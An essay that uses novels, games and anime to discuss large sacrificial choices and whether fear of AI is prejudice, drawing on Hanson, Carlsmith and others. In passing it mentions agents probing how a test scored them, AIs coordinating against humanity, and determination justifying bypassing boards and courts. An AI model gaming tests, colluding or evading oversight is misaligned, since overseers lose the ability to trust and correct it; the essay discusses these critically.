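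The 2025 game *princi/pal* lets researchers study the AI system inside it. Players teach a virtual pet right from wrong by explaining, in their own words, what it should do in various dilemmas, and the AI system uses their answers to develop the pet's character. Eventually the pet decides for itself. The designers analysed more than 12,000 answers and report that the AI drew broad conclusions from very little information, toned down extreme suggestions and fell back on its own moral biases when players gave no guidance. Nobody scripted this behaviour, and other researchers could check it by giving the system the same answers. The designers also report that players became anxious as their pets grew independent, which they compare to real concerns about alignment. That comparison is weaker because the designers had decided that the pets would stop asking for advice.

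## What do these stories teach about sacrifice?

At the end of *Mass Effect*, Shepard has a few minutes to decide the future of every intelligent species in the galaxy. Several other stories discussed on LessWrong give one person or a small crew a similarly large decision. Someone has to kill a great many people to save even more, or refuse and take the blame. Readers remember how the choice turned out and may draw a lesson from it, even though the author decided the outcome, usually by also deciding that the danger was real, that the sacrifice would work and that nobody had a better idea.

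### Fifteen billion people

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a human spaceship that meets two alien species near an exploding star. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die slowly. The Superhappies have abolished suffering among themselves, have better technology than anyone else, and can't bear to leave other species in pain. They propose changing all three species. Humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Babyeaters would stop eating children who can suffer. In return, humans and Superhappies would have extra babies and eat most of them before they became conscious.

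Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "normal" one, the Superhappies get their way. In the "true" one, a crew member drugs the captain, who would have kept his word to the aliens. The crew then fly to Huygens, a star system on the route to Earth where fifteen billion people live, and make its star explode so that the aliens can't follow. The inhabitants have three hours and 41 minutes to leave, which isn't long enough to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children.

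A president on Huygens objects. She says that nobody knows how close behind the aliens are, and that nobody has tested this way of closing the route. The crew might cause a flare that kills everyone on the planet and leaves the route open. She demands nine hours, enough to evacuate everybody, and threatens to destroy the ship if the crew refuse. Her own adviser then knocks her out. Her doubts were sensible, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for including them, but none of the characters answers them, and the method turns out to work.

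Yudkowsky also ruled out some ways the sacrifice could have failed. When a reader suggested that the aliens would soon find another route to humanity, he replied that the routes between stars bear no relation to ordinary space, so once this one was gone the species were very unlikely to meet again. When another reader asked why he had first considered blowing up Earth, he answered that Huygens hadn't occurred to him, and that he saw it was the better option as soon as it did. If the author, who controlled everything about the situation, could miss an option that spares Earth, a frightened crew with a few hours to decide could easily miss one too.

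In his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky says he wrote it partly to illustrate points about rational conduct. Many readers drew the opposite conclusion from the one he seems to have intended. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is that the "normal" ending is better than the "true" one. One reader would have turned down the aliens' changes if they were offered as a gift, but couldn't see preferring the deaths of 15 billion people. Another replied that an offer from someone so much more powerful is an order, and that nobody could be sure what the aliens intended. Yudkowsky described the aliens as about as nice as they could be while still opposing human values, and wondered how his readers' sympathy for them would turn out in real life.

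### The same choice without the guarantees

The story doesn't give the number of people living beyond Huygens. Suppose there are 150 billion, nobody on Huygens can escape, and the aliens' arrival would be as bad for each person as death. The table gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

| Decision | Aliens certain to come, sacrifice certain to work | Aliens 10% likely to come, sacrifice works half the time |
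|---|---|---|
| Leave Huygens alone | 165 billion | 16.5 billion |
| Destroy Huygens | 15 billion | 22.5 billion |

With both guarantees, destroying Huygens saves 150 billion people, and the 15 billion who die would have died anyway. Without the guarantees, the crew kill 15 billion people for certain, and there is still a 5% chance that the aliens come and reach the other 150 billion, which adds 7.5 billion expected deaths. Destroying Huygens then leads to six billion more expected deaths than sparing it, and there is a 90% chance that the aliens weren't coming at all.

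Destroying Huygens comes out better again if enough people are at stake. With the same probabilities, the break-even point is about 270 billion people living elsewhere, and counting everyone who might be born later can easily give a bigger number. By this calculation, whether such a sacrifice is right depends on numbers that the crew didn't have.

Readers who prefer the normal ending have a different reason, which applies even if both guarantees hold. The Superhappies don't plan to kill anybody. If being changed by them is less than one-eleventh as bad as dying, then 15 billion deaths are worse than letting them change all 165 billion people.

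The president's request for more time also deserved a calculation. If the aliens are certain to come eventually, and an evacuation would save everyone on Huygens, waiting is better unless the chance that the aliens arrive first is above about 9%. Yudkowsky told a reader that they would almost certainly arrive within eight days, but he didn't say how likely they were to arrive within the few hours she wanted.

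### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's trilogy, which begins with *The Three-Body Problem*, makes the danger certain by turning it into something like a law of nature. Aliens from a planet called Trisolaris have sent a fleet that will reach Earth in about four centuries. An astrophysicist, Luo Ji, works out why the rest of the universe seems silent. He compares it to a dark forest full of hidden hunters, and his argument goes roughly like this:

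1. Every civilisation wants to survive.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed.
3. Two civilisations that are light years apart can't be sure of each other's intentions, or of what the other believes about theirs.
4. A weak civilisation can become a strong one quickly, so waiting to find out is dangerous.
5. Anyone who discovers another civilisation should therefore destroy it, and everyone should hide.

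The advice to hide is much easier to defend than the advice to strike. If thousands of civilisations learn where you are, a single hostile one is enough to destroy you. But to justify striking first, you need to know something about the particular civilisation you have found. If one in ten is dangerous, nine out of ten strikes exterminate a species that would have done you no harm. The attack also has to use few resources, leave no survivors who can hit back, and not reveal where it came from. Liu gives his civilisations weapons that can destroy a star from a great distance, which meet most of these conditions.

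Luo Ji tests his theory by broadcasting the position of a distant star, and something destroys it. He then threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris. Doing so would also reveal Earth's position and doom both worlds, so the invaders back down. From then on, one person must be ready to carry out the threat. When Luo Ji grows old, the public replaces him with Cheng Xin, a kind and conscientious scientist. The aliens, who rate her deterrent value at only about 10%, attack immediately, and she can't bring herself to send the broadcast. The aliens then order nearly all of humanity into Australia, where people are supposed to fight each other for food.

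The crew of a distant human ship then make the broadcast themselves. Earth is no longer worth taking, so the invaders leave. Later, Cheng Xin makes her former boss, Wade, surrender when he threatens to use antimatter weapons to protect his banned research into light-speed ships. When someone finally attacks the solar system, only a light-speed ship can outrun the destruction, and Cheng Xin is in one of the two seats on the only one that exists.

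Many readers blame her. In a long LessWrong review, one writer called choosing her for the job a suicide pact but blamed the voters at least as much. The aliens could watch everything on Earth except people's thoughts, and deterrence depended only on whether they expected retaliation. Humanity chose someone it liked when it could have chosen someone the aliens would fear.

That is a good argument about whom to appoint, but it doesn't show that Cheng Xin should have sent the broadcast once the attack had begun. The threat had already failed, and as far as she knew, carrying it out would only get two worlds destroyed instead of one conquered. An enemy's belief that you will retaliate can be useful even if actually retaliating would be pointless. Her clearer mistake was accepting a job she should have known she couldn't do. Liu makes her refusal look worse by having the other crew's broadcast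 free the people in Australia, which she couldn't have foreseen. He also attributes her hesitation to motherly instinct, then has her compassion deprive humanity of its future a second time.

Liu had his characters reject or overlook other ways out. Humanity bans research into escape because not everyone could leave. The reviewer found this evil, and compared it to sinking the *Titanic* with everyone aboard because it had too few lifeboats. The reviewer would have spent the four centuries before the aliens arrive trying to make people more intelligent and to build an artificial general intelligence. A commenter replied that Liu had made true AI depend on physics that the aliens were blocking, and thought he did this to keep AI out of the story. Another reader defended Liu's low opinion of people, arguing that voters already punish politicians who solve difficult problems, so it isn't far-fetched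 for humanity to put its rescuers on trial. This argument could be right about people even if the universe isn't a dark forest.

### The child who didn't know

In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), another person decides for everyone, but without knowing it. Ender Wiggin is a brilliant child whom the military trains to fight the "buggers", insect-like aliens who have attacked Earth before. He destroys their home planet in what he believes is a final exam on a simulator, and the adults then tell him that the battle was real.

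Ender is horrified and spends the rest of his life trying to make amends. But Kessel (2004), in *Creating the Innocent Killer*, argues that Card arranged the plot so that readers would excuse Ender. Kessel, a science-fiction writer, finds the same pattern in Ender's earlier fights with other boys. A boy resents Ender's superiority and threatens him. The adults know and deliberately don't help. Ender tries to avoid a fight, has no choice, and wins with extreme violence. He doesn't find out that he has killed anyone, and he feels terrible.

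Card adds many details to the fight with a boy called Bonzo to get this result. Ender is naked and alone in the showers, and smaller than his attacker. Bonzo can't be reasoned with, enjoys the prospect of hurting him, and doesn't care that humanity may need Ender to survive. After Ender has clearly won, he keeps hitting Bonzo to make sure that nobody attacks him again. Readers learn only later, and at the same point, that Bonzo is dead and that Ender also killed a bully when he was six, in a fight some 240 pages earlier. They therefore don't have to judge either killing as it happens.

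Card has defended *Ender's Game* by contrasting Ender with Hitler, who knew what he was doing and meant to do it. Kessel agrees that Card wasn't writing an apology for Hitler, but replies that nobody in the real world commits genocide by accident. Ender knew what the weapon did to planets, and he was practising to do the same thing for real.

The commanders knew that the battle was real, and one of them tells Ender that they are the ones responsible. But after the war, a court tries the head of Ender's school only for his treatment of the children, and acquits him because he believed he was saving humanity. Card therefore divides the act between Ender, who fires without knowing the battle is real, and the adults, who know but leave the firing to him. The book doesn't really hold anyone to account for the extinction of a species.

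Some readers replied to Kessel that intentions obviously matter. He agreed in a 2009 postscript, writing that it would be cruel to judge people only by results. He rejects the idea that only intentions matter, which Card's sequel presents as the central doctrine of a religion that Ender founds. The Scholar's Stage's *A Few Thoughts on Ender's Game* argues that soldiers, like Ender, act on limited information, but they have to live with the consequences of their decisions, and their battlefields are nothing like his controlled training rooms.

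Smith College's *Ender’s Game Why Interpretation Is Good for Readers and the World* treats the novel as a story about compassion for an enemy. Much in the plot supports this. Ender discovers afterwards that the buggers had a complex civilisation and wanted to live in peace. They had realised that humans were intelligent, and they weren't going to attack again. Unlike Liu, Card didn't make the threat certain. The adults were sure of it but were wrong, so the sacrifice saved nobody. A reader could reasonably take this as a warning against striking first. Kessel's complaint still applies, because Card shows that the mistake was terrible but works hard to keep Ender from being at fault.

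### "No matter what"

Kessel thinks *Ender's Game* appeals to people who want to be blameless. The hero of Yudkowsky's HPMOR, Harry, instead takes the blame for everything. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* draws its definition from a conversation in the book about school bullying. Harry tells Hermione that reporting the bullies to Professor McGonagall doesn't finish her job. If McGonagall fails to stop them, he says, it is still Hermione's fault, and neither obeying the rules nor trying her best is an excuse.

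Yudkowsky (2008), in *Something to Protect*, had already borrowed a similar idea from fiction. He wrote that a hero in Western comics gets his powers from something like a spider bite. In the Japanese series *X*, each of the good characters draws power from one person they want to protect, and loses it through despair if that person dies. Yudkowsky thought rationality worked in a similar way, because people who care about something more than their own way of thinking will change how they think when it isn't working. One reader had nothing that mattered so desperately. They understood Yudkowsky to be saying that just picking a cause was no use, and asked what to do instead.

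That same month, Yudkowsky had asked readers whether they would rather save 400 lives for certain or have a 90% chance of saving 500. He favoured the gamble because it saves 450 people on average. The question gave readers real practice at trade-offs, and they could argue with it. One asked whether the choice would come up only once and whether the 500 were the last people on Earth. Harry's speech, by contrast, contains no probabilities. Someone who resolves to get the job done no matter what still has to find out whether it needs doing, and whether their plan is more likely to help than to hurt.

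In 2014, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, then a new nurse, started a discussion on LessWrong about whether heroic responsibility suits ordinary people in ordinary jobs. It drew over 200 comments. One commenter thought hospitals should be organised so that patients' health never depends on someone choosing to be heroic. Another would have had Harry tell McGonagall, watch what happened, and escalate if the bullying went on. Defenders replied that heroic responsibility doesn't forbid delegating. In their view, if someone you rely on lets you down, you should conclude that you trusted them too much, not that the failure was theirs and no longer your concern.

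The advice is good when understood that way. A nurse can follow it without deciding anything on behalf of humanity, by reporting a wrong dose and then checking that somebody has corrected it.

The idea becomes more worrying when the job is to save the world. In a later discussion, a LessWrong contributor suggested that heroic responsibility, or something like it, had helped cause the race to build superintelligence. Several companies are forcing the technology on everyone without asking, and each can say that it is trying to save the world. The contributor thought the idea would also seem to oblige Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to fight his board's attempt to fire him if he believed the board was obstructing his mission. Boards, courts and the need for consent limit the damage that mistaken people can do, and someone who must succeed no matter what has a reason to bypass them.

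Others disagreed about the facts. One doubted that the heads of the big AI companies were acting out of heroic responsibility, and thought that some of them, especially Altman, mostly wanted power. Another pointed out that a chief executive can fight to keep his job without a theory from a Harry Potter story, and quoted Yudkowsky's fiction and essays to show that he tells people to follow moral rules even when the stakes are enormous. A third said that rationality can also make bad people more dangerous, but nobody concludes that good people should give it up. The contributor answered that Yudkowsky had once planned to build a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe, which suggested that the mistake was hard to avoid even for the person who wrote the warnings.

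Nobody in the exchange had evidence about what motivated the companies' leaders, so they couldn't settle how much the idea had contributed. The objection about institutions doesn't depend on the answer, because it applies to anyone who is sincere, determined and wrong.

One forum post is titled *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*. A reader agreed that determination doesn't guarantee good results, but still saw it as a sign of moral strength. *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more practical reason to avoid heroic responsibility. People talk themselves into a gamble because even a 1% chance of success would make it worthwhile, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%. Success would then have to be worth a million times what they give up, rather than 100 times. Someone with perfect judgement could take on heroic responsibility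 safely, but the post argues that people's judgement is bad enough that they usually do better by staying closer to normal practice.

One defender in the argument about AI companies named Stanislav Petrov as someone who had great influence without being corrupted by it. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty one night in September 1983 when an early-warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. He had minutes to decide whether the warning was real and could not be sure. He later put the odds at about even. He correctly reported a false alarm.

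## Is fear of AI a form of prejudice?

In *Ender's Game*, the commanders destroy a species that nobody has managed to talk to. In other stories the strangers can talk, and people have to decide whether to believe them. Sometimes people enslave or hunt a being that turns out to be a person, and sometimes they trust one that only resembles a person. Readers who picture AI as the hunted person will tend to see fear of it as bigotry, while those who picture it as a dangerous impostor will tend to see sympathy for it as a trap.

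### Robots with feelings

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) takes place at a factory that makes artificial workers out of something like living flesh. The managers insist that these robots feel nothing. Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding and grinds its teeth. The managers treat this as a fault and scrap the robot, but a visitor called Helena thinks the behavior is the sign of a soul. The managers want robots to feel pain, but only because robots that can't feel injuries keep damaging themselves. Later, a scientist secretly makes some of the robots more human at Helena's request. The robots revolt and kill everybody except one builder. In the last act, two robots fall in love, and each offers to die so that the other can live.

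By the end of *R.U.R.*, Čapek has left little doubt that the robots Primus and Helena are people in every way that matters. Robots have also exterminated humanity. Whether a being can suffer is a separate question from whether it is dangerous, and the play's robots can suffer and are dangerous.

*Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 video game, is more straightforwardly about prejudice. Players control three androids in 2038, when people use androids as servants and make them ride in a separate compartment at the back of the bus. When an android stops obeying, the authorities label it a "deviant" and hunt it down. One of the three, Kara, runs away with Alice, a little girl whose father mistreats her. Late in the game, players learn that Alice is an android too, and the writers evidently hope players will care about her just as much.

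The game's writers decided that androids like Kara have feelings and want ordinary things such as safety, freedom and a family. Human actors supplied the faces and voices, so players recognise those feelings at once. If real AI systems were like Kara, training them to obey would be like breaking a slave's will, and a researcher who tested them for disobedience would resemble a slave-catcher. But a real chatbot that begged for its freedom would be much harder to interpret, because its developers trained it on text that includes people begging for theirs.

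Stories about prejudice usually depend on a sameness that the prejudiced characters fail to see. In *Grappling with ideas of EA, Climate Change, Transhumanism, Identity Continuity, and Othering*, a novelist asks LessWrong users for advice on a story about two hostile peoples, the Elvans and the Orcans, who are both "just Human After All". The plot also includes artificially intelligent nanobots, but the novelist makes them obedient, explaining that there isn't room for rogue AIs in a story about prejudice. This makes sense for the novel, but it leaves out the question of whether a real AI is safe.

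### The demons of *Frieren*

*Frieren: Beyond Journey's End* is a Japanese manga and animated series about Frieren, a thousand-year-old elf who is slowly learning to understand the humans she outlives. Its demons look like elegant people with horns. Anime Feminist explains that they most likely evolved from a creature that lured its prey by imitating human cries for help. They now speak fluently, but Flamme, the mage who taught Frieren, says they use words only to deceive. They spend most of their lives alone and feel no compassion or guilt.

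In one flashback, Frieren and her companions corner a demon child that has eaten a village girl. It cries out for its mother, and they hesitate. The village chief takes it in, and for a while it lives in his house without harming anyone. Then it kills him and offers his daughter to the dead girl's mother as a replacement, expecting this to stop her from hating it. Demons don't raise their young, so Frieren asks why it had called for a mother. It answers that the word keeps humans from killing it.

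Viewers of *Frieren* have no reason to doubt Flamme, because the show's demons keep proving her right. Players of *Mass Effect* eventually hear the geth's side of the war, but a demon's side of the story would be another trick.

An Anime Feminist essay objects that this repeats an old excuse for killing. Fantasy writers have long used races that are evil by nature so that a gentle hero can slaughter them and remain gentle. In the series *Goblin Slayer*, someone asks the hero whether there are good goblins, and he replies that the only good ones never come out of their holes. The essay credits *Frieren* with avoiding the ugly caricatures, since its demons are as attractive as its heroes, but argues that the audience still gets a "free pass" to wish for the destruction of a species.

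The essay also points out that the writers break their own rule that demons feel no malice. A demon called Lugner passes up a lethal attack to drag out a fight for revenge, and seems to enjoy it. The writers give Übel, a human who happily tries out deadly spells on people, the complexity they deny to demons. The essay's preferred example is *The Promised Neverland*, in which demons raise human children for food. Readers eventually discover that rulers of both species set up this system to keep power, and that the two peoples could have lived together.

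In *Frieren's Demon Problem*, Jones and Dupree defend the series. They argue that elves and orcs in most fantasy are "just humans with extra bits", so audiences expect any strange race to stand for a real group of people. *Frieren*'s demons take advantage of the same expectation, because the characters see someone who looks and talks like them and assume that it thinks like them. On this reading, the series avoids a clumsy allegory about race by making the demons too inhuman to stand for anybody. But Jones and Dupree aren't entirely satisfied with this defence. The townspeople who negotiate with demons look like fools, Frieren turns out to be right to attack on sight, and one of the critics is still unsure what viewers are supposed to learn.

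The idea of a predator like this is coherent. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that answer. However, people have made Flamme's claims about real human groups, saying that they lie by nature, that their good behaviour is a trick, and that their children will grow up to be the same. Those claims were false, and people used them to justify massacres. The same form of reasoning reaches a true conclusion in *Frieren* only because the writers made its premises true. It is dangerous for a viewer to learn to recognise this kind of argument but not to ask how anyone knows its premises are true.

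### Is a chatbot like a demon?

Some viewers compared the demons to AI. In *Sousou no Frieren, episode 8*, a discussion thread that uses the series' Japanese title, one viewer wrote that demons think much as ChatGPT does. The viewer said that chatbots "excel at producing something that humans approve of", but that if you probe far enough, you find that the human manner is a facade. Another viewer agreed and compared a chatbot's grasp of language to taxidermy, which preserves only the surface, but added that demons, unlike chatbots, understand what people tell them.

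The comparison is useful only for showing that a chatbot's account of its feelings is, on its own, weak evidence that it has them. Developers train chatbots on human writing and reward answers that people like, so a chatbot could write a moving account of loneliness whether or not it was lonely. Developers can also train a chatbot to deny having feelings, so a denial is no better as evidence.

None of this is a reason to think that a chatbot secretly wants to hurt people. The viewer who made the comparison also objected that chatbots generally want approval, while demons want to survive and eat humans. *Frieren* has two premises about demons: their words reveal nothing about their feelings, and their real motives are murderous. Someone can accept a version of the first premise for chatbots and see no grounds for the second.

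But wanting approval isn't always harmless. The demon child in *Frieren* killed the chief to please somebody. As another viewer in the thread pointed out, it might have kept living peacefully in the village if it had not misunderstood people so badly, although it might also have failed later in some other way. This is closer to the story of King Midas than to a predator stalking its prey, and it is probably the part of *Frieren* that most resembles the alignment problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to find out how a test was scoring them. It is a guess that chatbots "want" approval, since training a system to win approval doesn't guarantee that it will end up pursuing approval.

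The first viewer asked whether you would still call a demon a monster if it spent its whole life acting like a kind and thoughtful person and never harmed anyone.

### Orcs and Ferguson's surveys

Critics argued about orcs long before they argued about *Frieren*. Orcs are the brutal foot soldiers of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and a standard enemy in *Dungeons & Dragons*, a tabletop game in which players play adventurers. Mendez Hodes set out to show that orcs grew out of British prejudices about non-white people in general, but concluded that Tolkien had deliberately based them on hostile stereotypes of Asians. In a letter, Tolkien described orcs as "degraded and repulsive versions of the (to Europeans) least lovely Mongol-types", though he generally denied that they stood for any real people. History Workshop's *White Supremacy and Medievalism in Online Dungeons and Dragons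 Communities* quotes the novelist N. K. Jemisin, who says that orcs let players bring "faceless savage dark hordes" into a game and then "gleefully go genocidal on them".

A blogger who writes about role-playing games answered that orcs are mythical monsters, that they have no genes and aren't a race, and that treating them as a claim about heredity is a category error. Another player found this argument easier to accept for fiends, which in D&D consist of raw evil, than for orcs, which are born as babies. The blog post *evil species* quotes this player and replies that the racist narrative would survive even if everyone agreed to call orcs demons. Neither description fits an AI system well, since it isn't born or made of evil, and its behaviour depends heavily on how people train it.

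The psychologist Christopher Ferguson tested part of this dispute in 2022 by surveying 308 adults, 38% of them non-white and 17% of them D&D players. He measured ethnocentrism (roughly, preferring one's own ethnic group and avoiding others) and asked what people thought of a description of orcs as inherently evil. Playing D&D wasn't associated with greater ethnocentrism. Only 10.2% found the description offensive, but when he later asked whether the same description was racist, 34% said yes. These answers didn't differ by race or experience of the game.

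Ferguson thinks the blunter question may have primed people to see racism they hadn't noticed. That is possible, but the two questions also mean different things, since someone can judge a description racist without being personally offended by it. The finding about players is reassuring but imprecise. The sample included only about 52 players, so by a rough calculation the survey would probably have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. As with the surveys of film viewers, another weakness is that people choose whether to play.

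In *Do visual depictions of monster orcs involve visual racial stereotypes?*, Ferguson (2024) checked 78 pictures of orcs from D&D and the Tolkien films for ten features of old racist cartoons, such as exaggerated lips or buck teeth. The features were rare, with the main exceptions being very dark skin, in 20% of the pictures from Peter Jackson's films, and ponytails, in 13% of those from D&D. They never appeared in combination, which suggests that the artists weren't copying the cartoons. But most of the case against Tolkien is about his words and the idea of a race that is evil by birth, and a study of pictures can't test either. Ferguson also speculates that people who see stereotypes in orcs may be projecting their own prejudices, but he collected no evidence about that.

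*The Resident Evil study* (Ferguson, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 103 students to spend half an hour shooting zombies in one of two similar games. Most of the zombies were black in one game and white in the other. Which game the students played had no effect on their ethnocentrism. After playing, each student decided how long a black or white woman should keep her hand in painfully cold water. Students who had shot mostly white zombies chose about 10 seconds for a white woman and 8 for a black woman. Those who had shot mostly black zombies chose about 6 seconds for a white woman and 9 for a black woman. This pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and half an hour of play is weak evidence about the effects of playing for years.

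*Monstrous Adventurers* accepts that D&D may not make anyone racist, but argues that the game still reproduces the logic by which people divide others into races. Ferguson's surveys don't test that claim. They also don't test whether stories about evil species make people more hostile to unfamiliar minds, which is what matters for AI. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people episodes of *Frieren* or scenes from *Detroit* and then asking how far they trust a chatbot.

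### Hanson's accusation

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky about moral fiction, thinks prejudice explains much of the fear of AI. In a 2023 essay that Panickssery excerpted for the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that "some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind" and that fear can grow because people don't know what AIs will be like.

Hanson developed the argument in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, after a series of recorded conversations with people who disagreed about the risk. He concluded that the best single explanation of their differences was how much they "other" AIs, meaning how strongly they side with humans as "us" against AIs as "them". People who are partial to their own race, gender or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to believe that each side shares a fixed essence. Hanson sees the same pattern in people who fear AI. They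 expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together. They attribute peace among humans to goodwill, while Hanson attributes it to law and competition. They also want AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us", which nobody demands of most people or companies.

Hanson himself compares AIs to children. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that people should free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what to become. He points out that human descendants will also grow stronger than their elders, come to hold values their elders would dislike, and push them aside, perhaps violently. But calling AIs our children also assumes that they will inherit a good deal from us, and alignment researchers are unsure whether they will inherit our values.

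Hanson's evidence is that these opinions go together, which he says would be puzzling unless partiality was the cause. But a single factual belief could also be the cause. Anyone who thinks that current methods are likely to produce very alien minds will also expect those minds to change in unfamiliar ways, care less about human laws and be more dangerous. Hanson's optimistic opinions fit together in the same way, and a critic could just as easily attribute them to his fondness for growth and new technology. One could separate bias from belief by checking whether people who favour their own nation or ethnic group are also more afraid of AI, but Hanson reports no such comparison.

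Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, replied in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024). He reconstructs the accusation roughly like this:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They expect AIs to be likelier to kill people and seize their property, and likelier to create a future without value.
2. Those expectations are false.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

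Whether fear of AI is prejudice depends almost entirely on whether the expectations behind it are false. If they are true, people who fear AIs more than humans are responding to a real difference. We can't settle that question with psychology, so calling the fear prejudice can't replace arguing about what AIs will be like.

Hanson thinks AIs will be safe enough. People will build them to fill human roles, so he expects them to share many human habits and values, and to face the same laws and competition as everyone else. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have values similar to ours. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the power to enforce them.

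Carlsmith is more troubled by the comparison with human descendants. If future humans would have values that horrify us even after careful reflection, that seems a reason to worry about them too. But trying to control the values of people who don't exist yet feels tyrannical, and he thinks those who want to shape the values of AIs should feel some of the same discomfort.

One of his readers thought he had missed part of Hanson's point. Prejudiced people tend to see outsiders as all alike, and many stories about an AI takeover assume that AIs will unite against humanity. Intelligent people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a team. Another commenter replied that if none of the AIs were aligned, their failure to unite might make little difference to us. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because thousands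 of AI agents can be copies of one system with the same training, which would make it easier for them to coordinate than for intelligent strangers.

A reader of Hanson's essay suggested that Hanson imagines descendants with unfamiliar values, while the people he criticises imagine something more like automated factories that go on building cars after everyone is dead. Mourning humanity in that case wouldn't be bigotry towards the factories. People have often been wrong to decide that another tribe had no minds worth caring about, but they are right to think so of many objects.

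### The Borg, the octopus and the bear

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to be far more dangerous than Hanson does, but he also objects to prejudging it from fiction. He has remarked that drawing conclusions from the Borg, the half-machine beings in *Star Trek* who share one mind and absorb other species by force, is stereotyping without evidence. People with an ordinary stereotype have usually met someone from the group, or think they know someone who has, but nobody has met a Borg. The remark applies equally to friendly machines, since expecting AIs to be gentle because Alice was gentle is also stereotyping.

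In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Carlsmith discusses two documentaries about people and wild animals. *My Octopus Teacher* follows Craig Foster, a film-maker who visits a wild octopus every day until she rides on his hand. *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had treated the bears like "people wearing bear costumes".

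Carlsmith thinks that AIs will be "wearing human costumes", because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are. Flamme gives a similar warning, but Carlsmith doesn't claim to know what is underneath. He also thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they didn't return the feeling, and complains that talk of paperclip maximisers makes it too easy to imagine a blank machine. An AI could be conscious and still kill people, as human murderers do. He wants people to stay alert to both possibilities and hopes they won't see either "too late".

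That advice is good but hard to follow, because it doesn't cover what to do when a system asks you not to switch it off. The bear example is better evidence than Frieren's demons because Treadwell really died, but it is evidence about bears rather than AI.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum applied Carlsmith's ideas to fantasy. Carlsmith contrasts "yang", imposing your will on the world, with "yin", accepting the world as it is. The reader finds both in Clive Barker's novel *Imajica*, in which the god Hapexamendios hides his plan to wipe everything clean, while gentler goddesses try to live with whoever comes to them. The reader's other example is the video game series *Destiny*, in which three young members of an insect-like species become some of the series' worst enemies after accepting a terrible power. They accept it to save their people from a cataclysm, without knowing that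 the being who offered it had invented the cataclysm.

The reader uses *Destiny* to argue that we might forgive enemies who had no better choice, and concludes that the world needs both gentleness and force. The backstory helps players imagine an enemy who is both guilty and a victim, like Čapek's robots. The point about forgiveness applies to AI more easily than the point about balance. If a company trained a system badly and it hurt someone, we would have good reason to stop the system but little reason to hate it. How much force is enough depends on how dangerous the AI is, and we can't learn that from *Imajica*.

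### White machines

Race also enters stories about AI in a way that doesn't fit Hanson's accusation. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, observe that people mostly portray AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They find this in humanoid robots, chatbots, virtual assistants, stock images, film and television. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people asked to identify a robot's race do so easily.

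Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why intelligent machines are depicted as white. Most of the people who design and depict them work in largely white surroundings, where white is the default. White culture also associates intelligence mainly with white people, so it depicts intelligent machines as white. And a utopia with white robot servants has no need of people of colour, even as workers. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Dihal adds that AI often outsmarts humanity in stories, and that white culture can't imagine losing to superior beings who resemble the races it has called inferior.

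Mendez Hodes thinks orcs resemble the usual targets of racism. If fear of AI were simply racism with a new target, one might expect menacing AIs to do the same, but Cave and Dihal find nearly the reverse. They describe a prejudice that places machines above some people, rather than one against machines. Dihal worries that this could matter as automated systems help to make decisions about jobs and criminal justice.

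Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) answers that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not white oppression. That is a fair description of the technology, but Cave and Dihal were writing about how people picture it. A better objection is that many English-language films have cast white actors in most of the leading roles, human or not, which could explain most of what Cave and Dihal found. To assess this, one would need to know whether AI characters are white more often than other characters in similar films. Dihal's explanation of takeover stories also predicts that AIs who defeat humanity will be white more often than AIs who serve it, which one could test by counting films.

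Other critics asked for more detail. In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) calls for more attention to gender and to the different ways AI is made to seem white. According to a later commentary, Cave and Dihal's essay overlooked the range of identities in AI films, especially *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a reclusive inventor builds several women. Cave and Dihal reply to Park in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, because white machines get a wide range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. *Ex Machina* partly supports them. The robot who looks East Asian is a silent servant, although she stabs the inventor, and the robot who outwits everyone looks white.

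### Would the caution yield to evidence?

People who fear AI can reply that caution about the goals of an unknown mind isn't prejudice, as long as they would drop it given evidence against it. Similarly, the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that a prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge can't reverse it. By this standard, someone who won't give a stranger their house keys is being cautious, and becomes prejudiced if they still refuse because of the stranger's race after learning that the stranger is honest.

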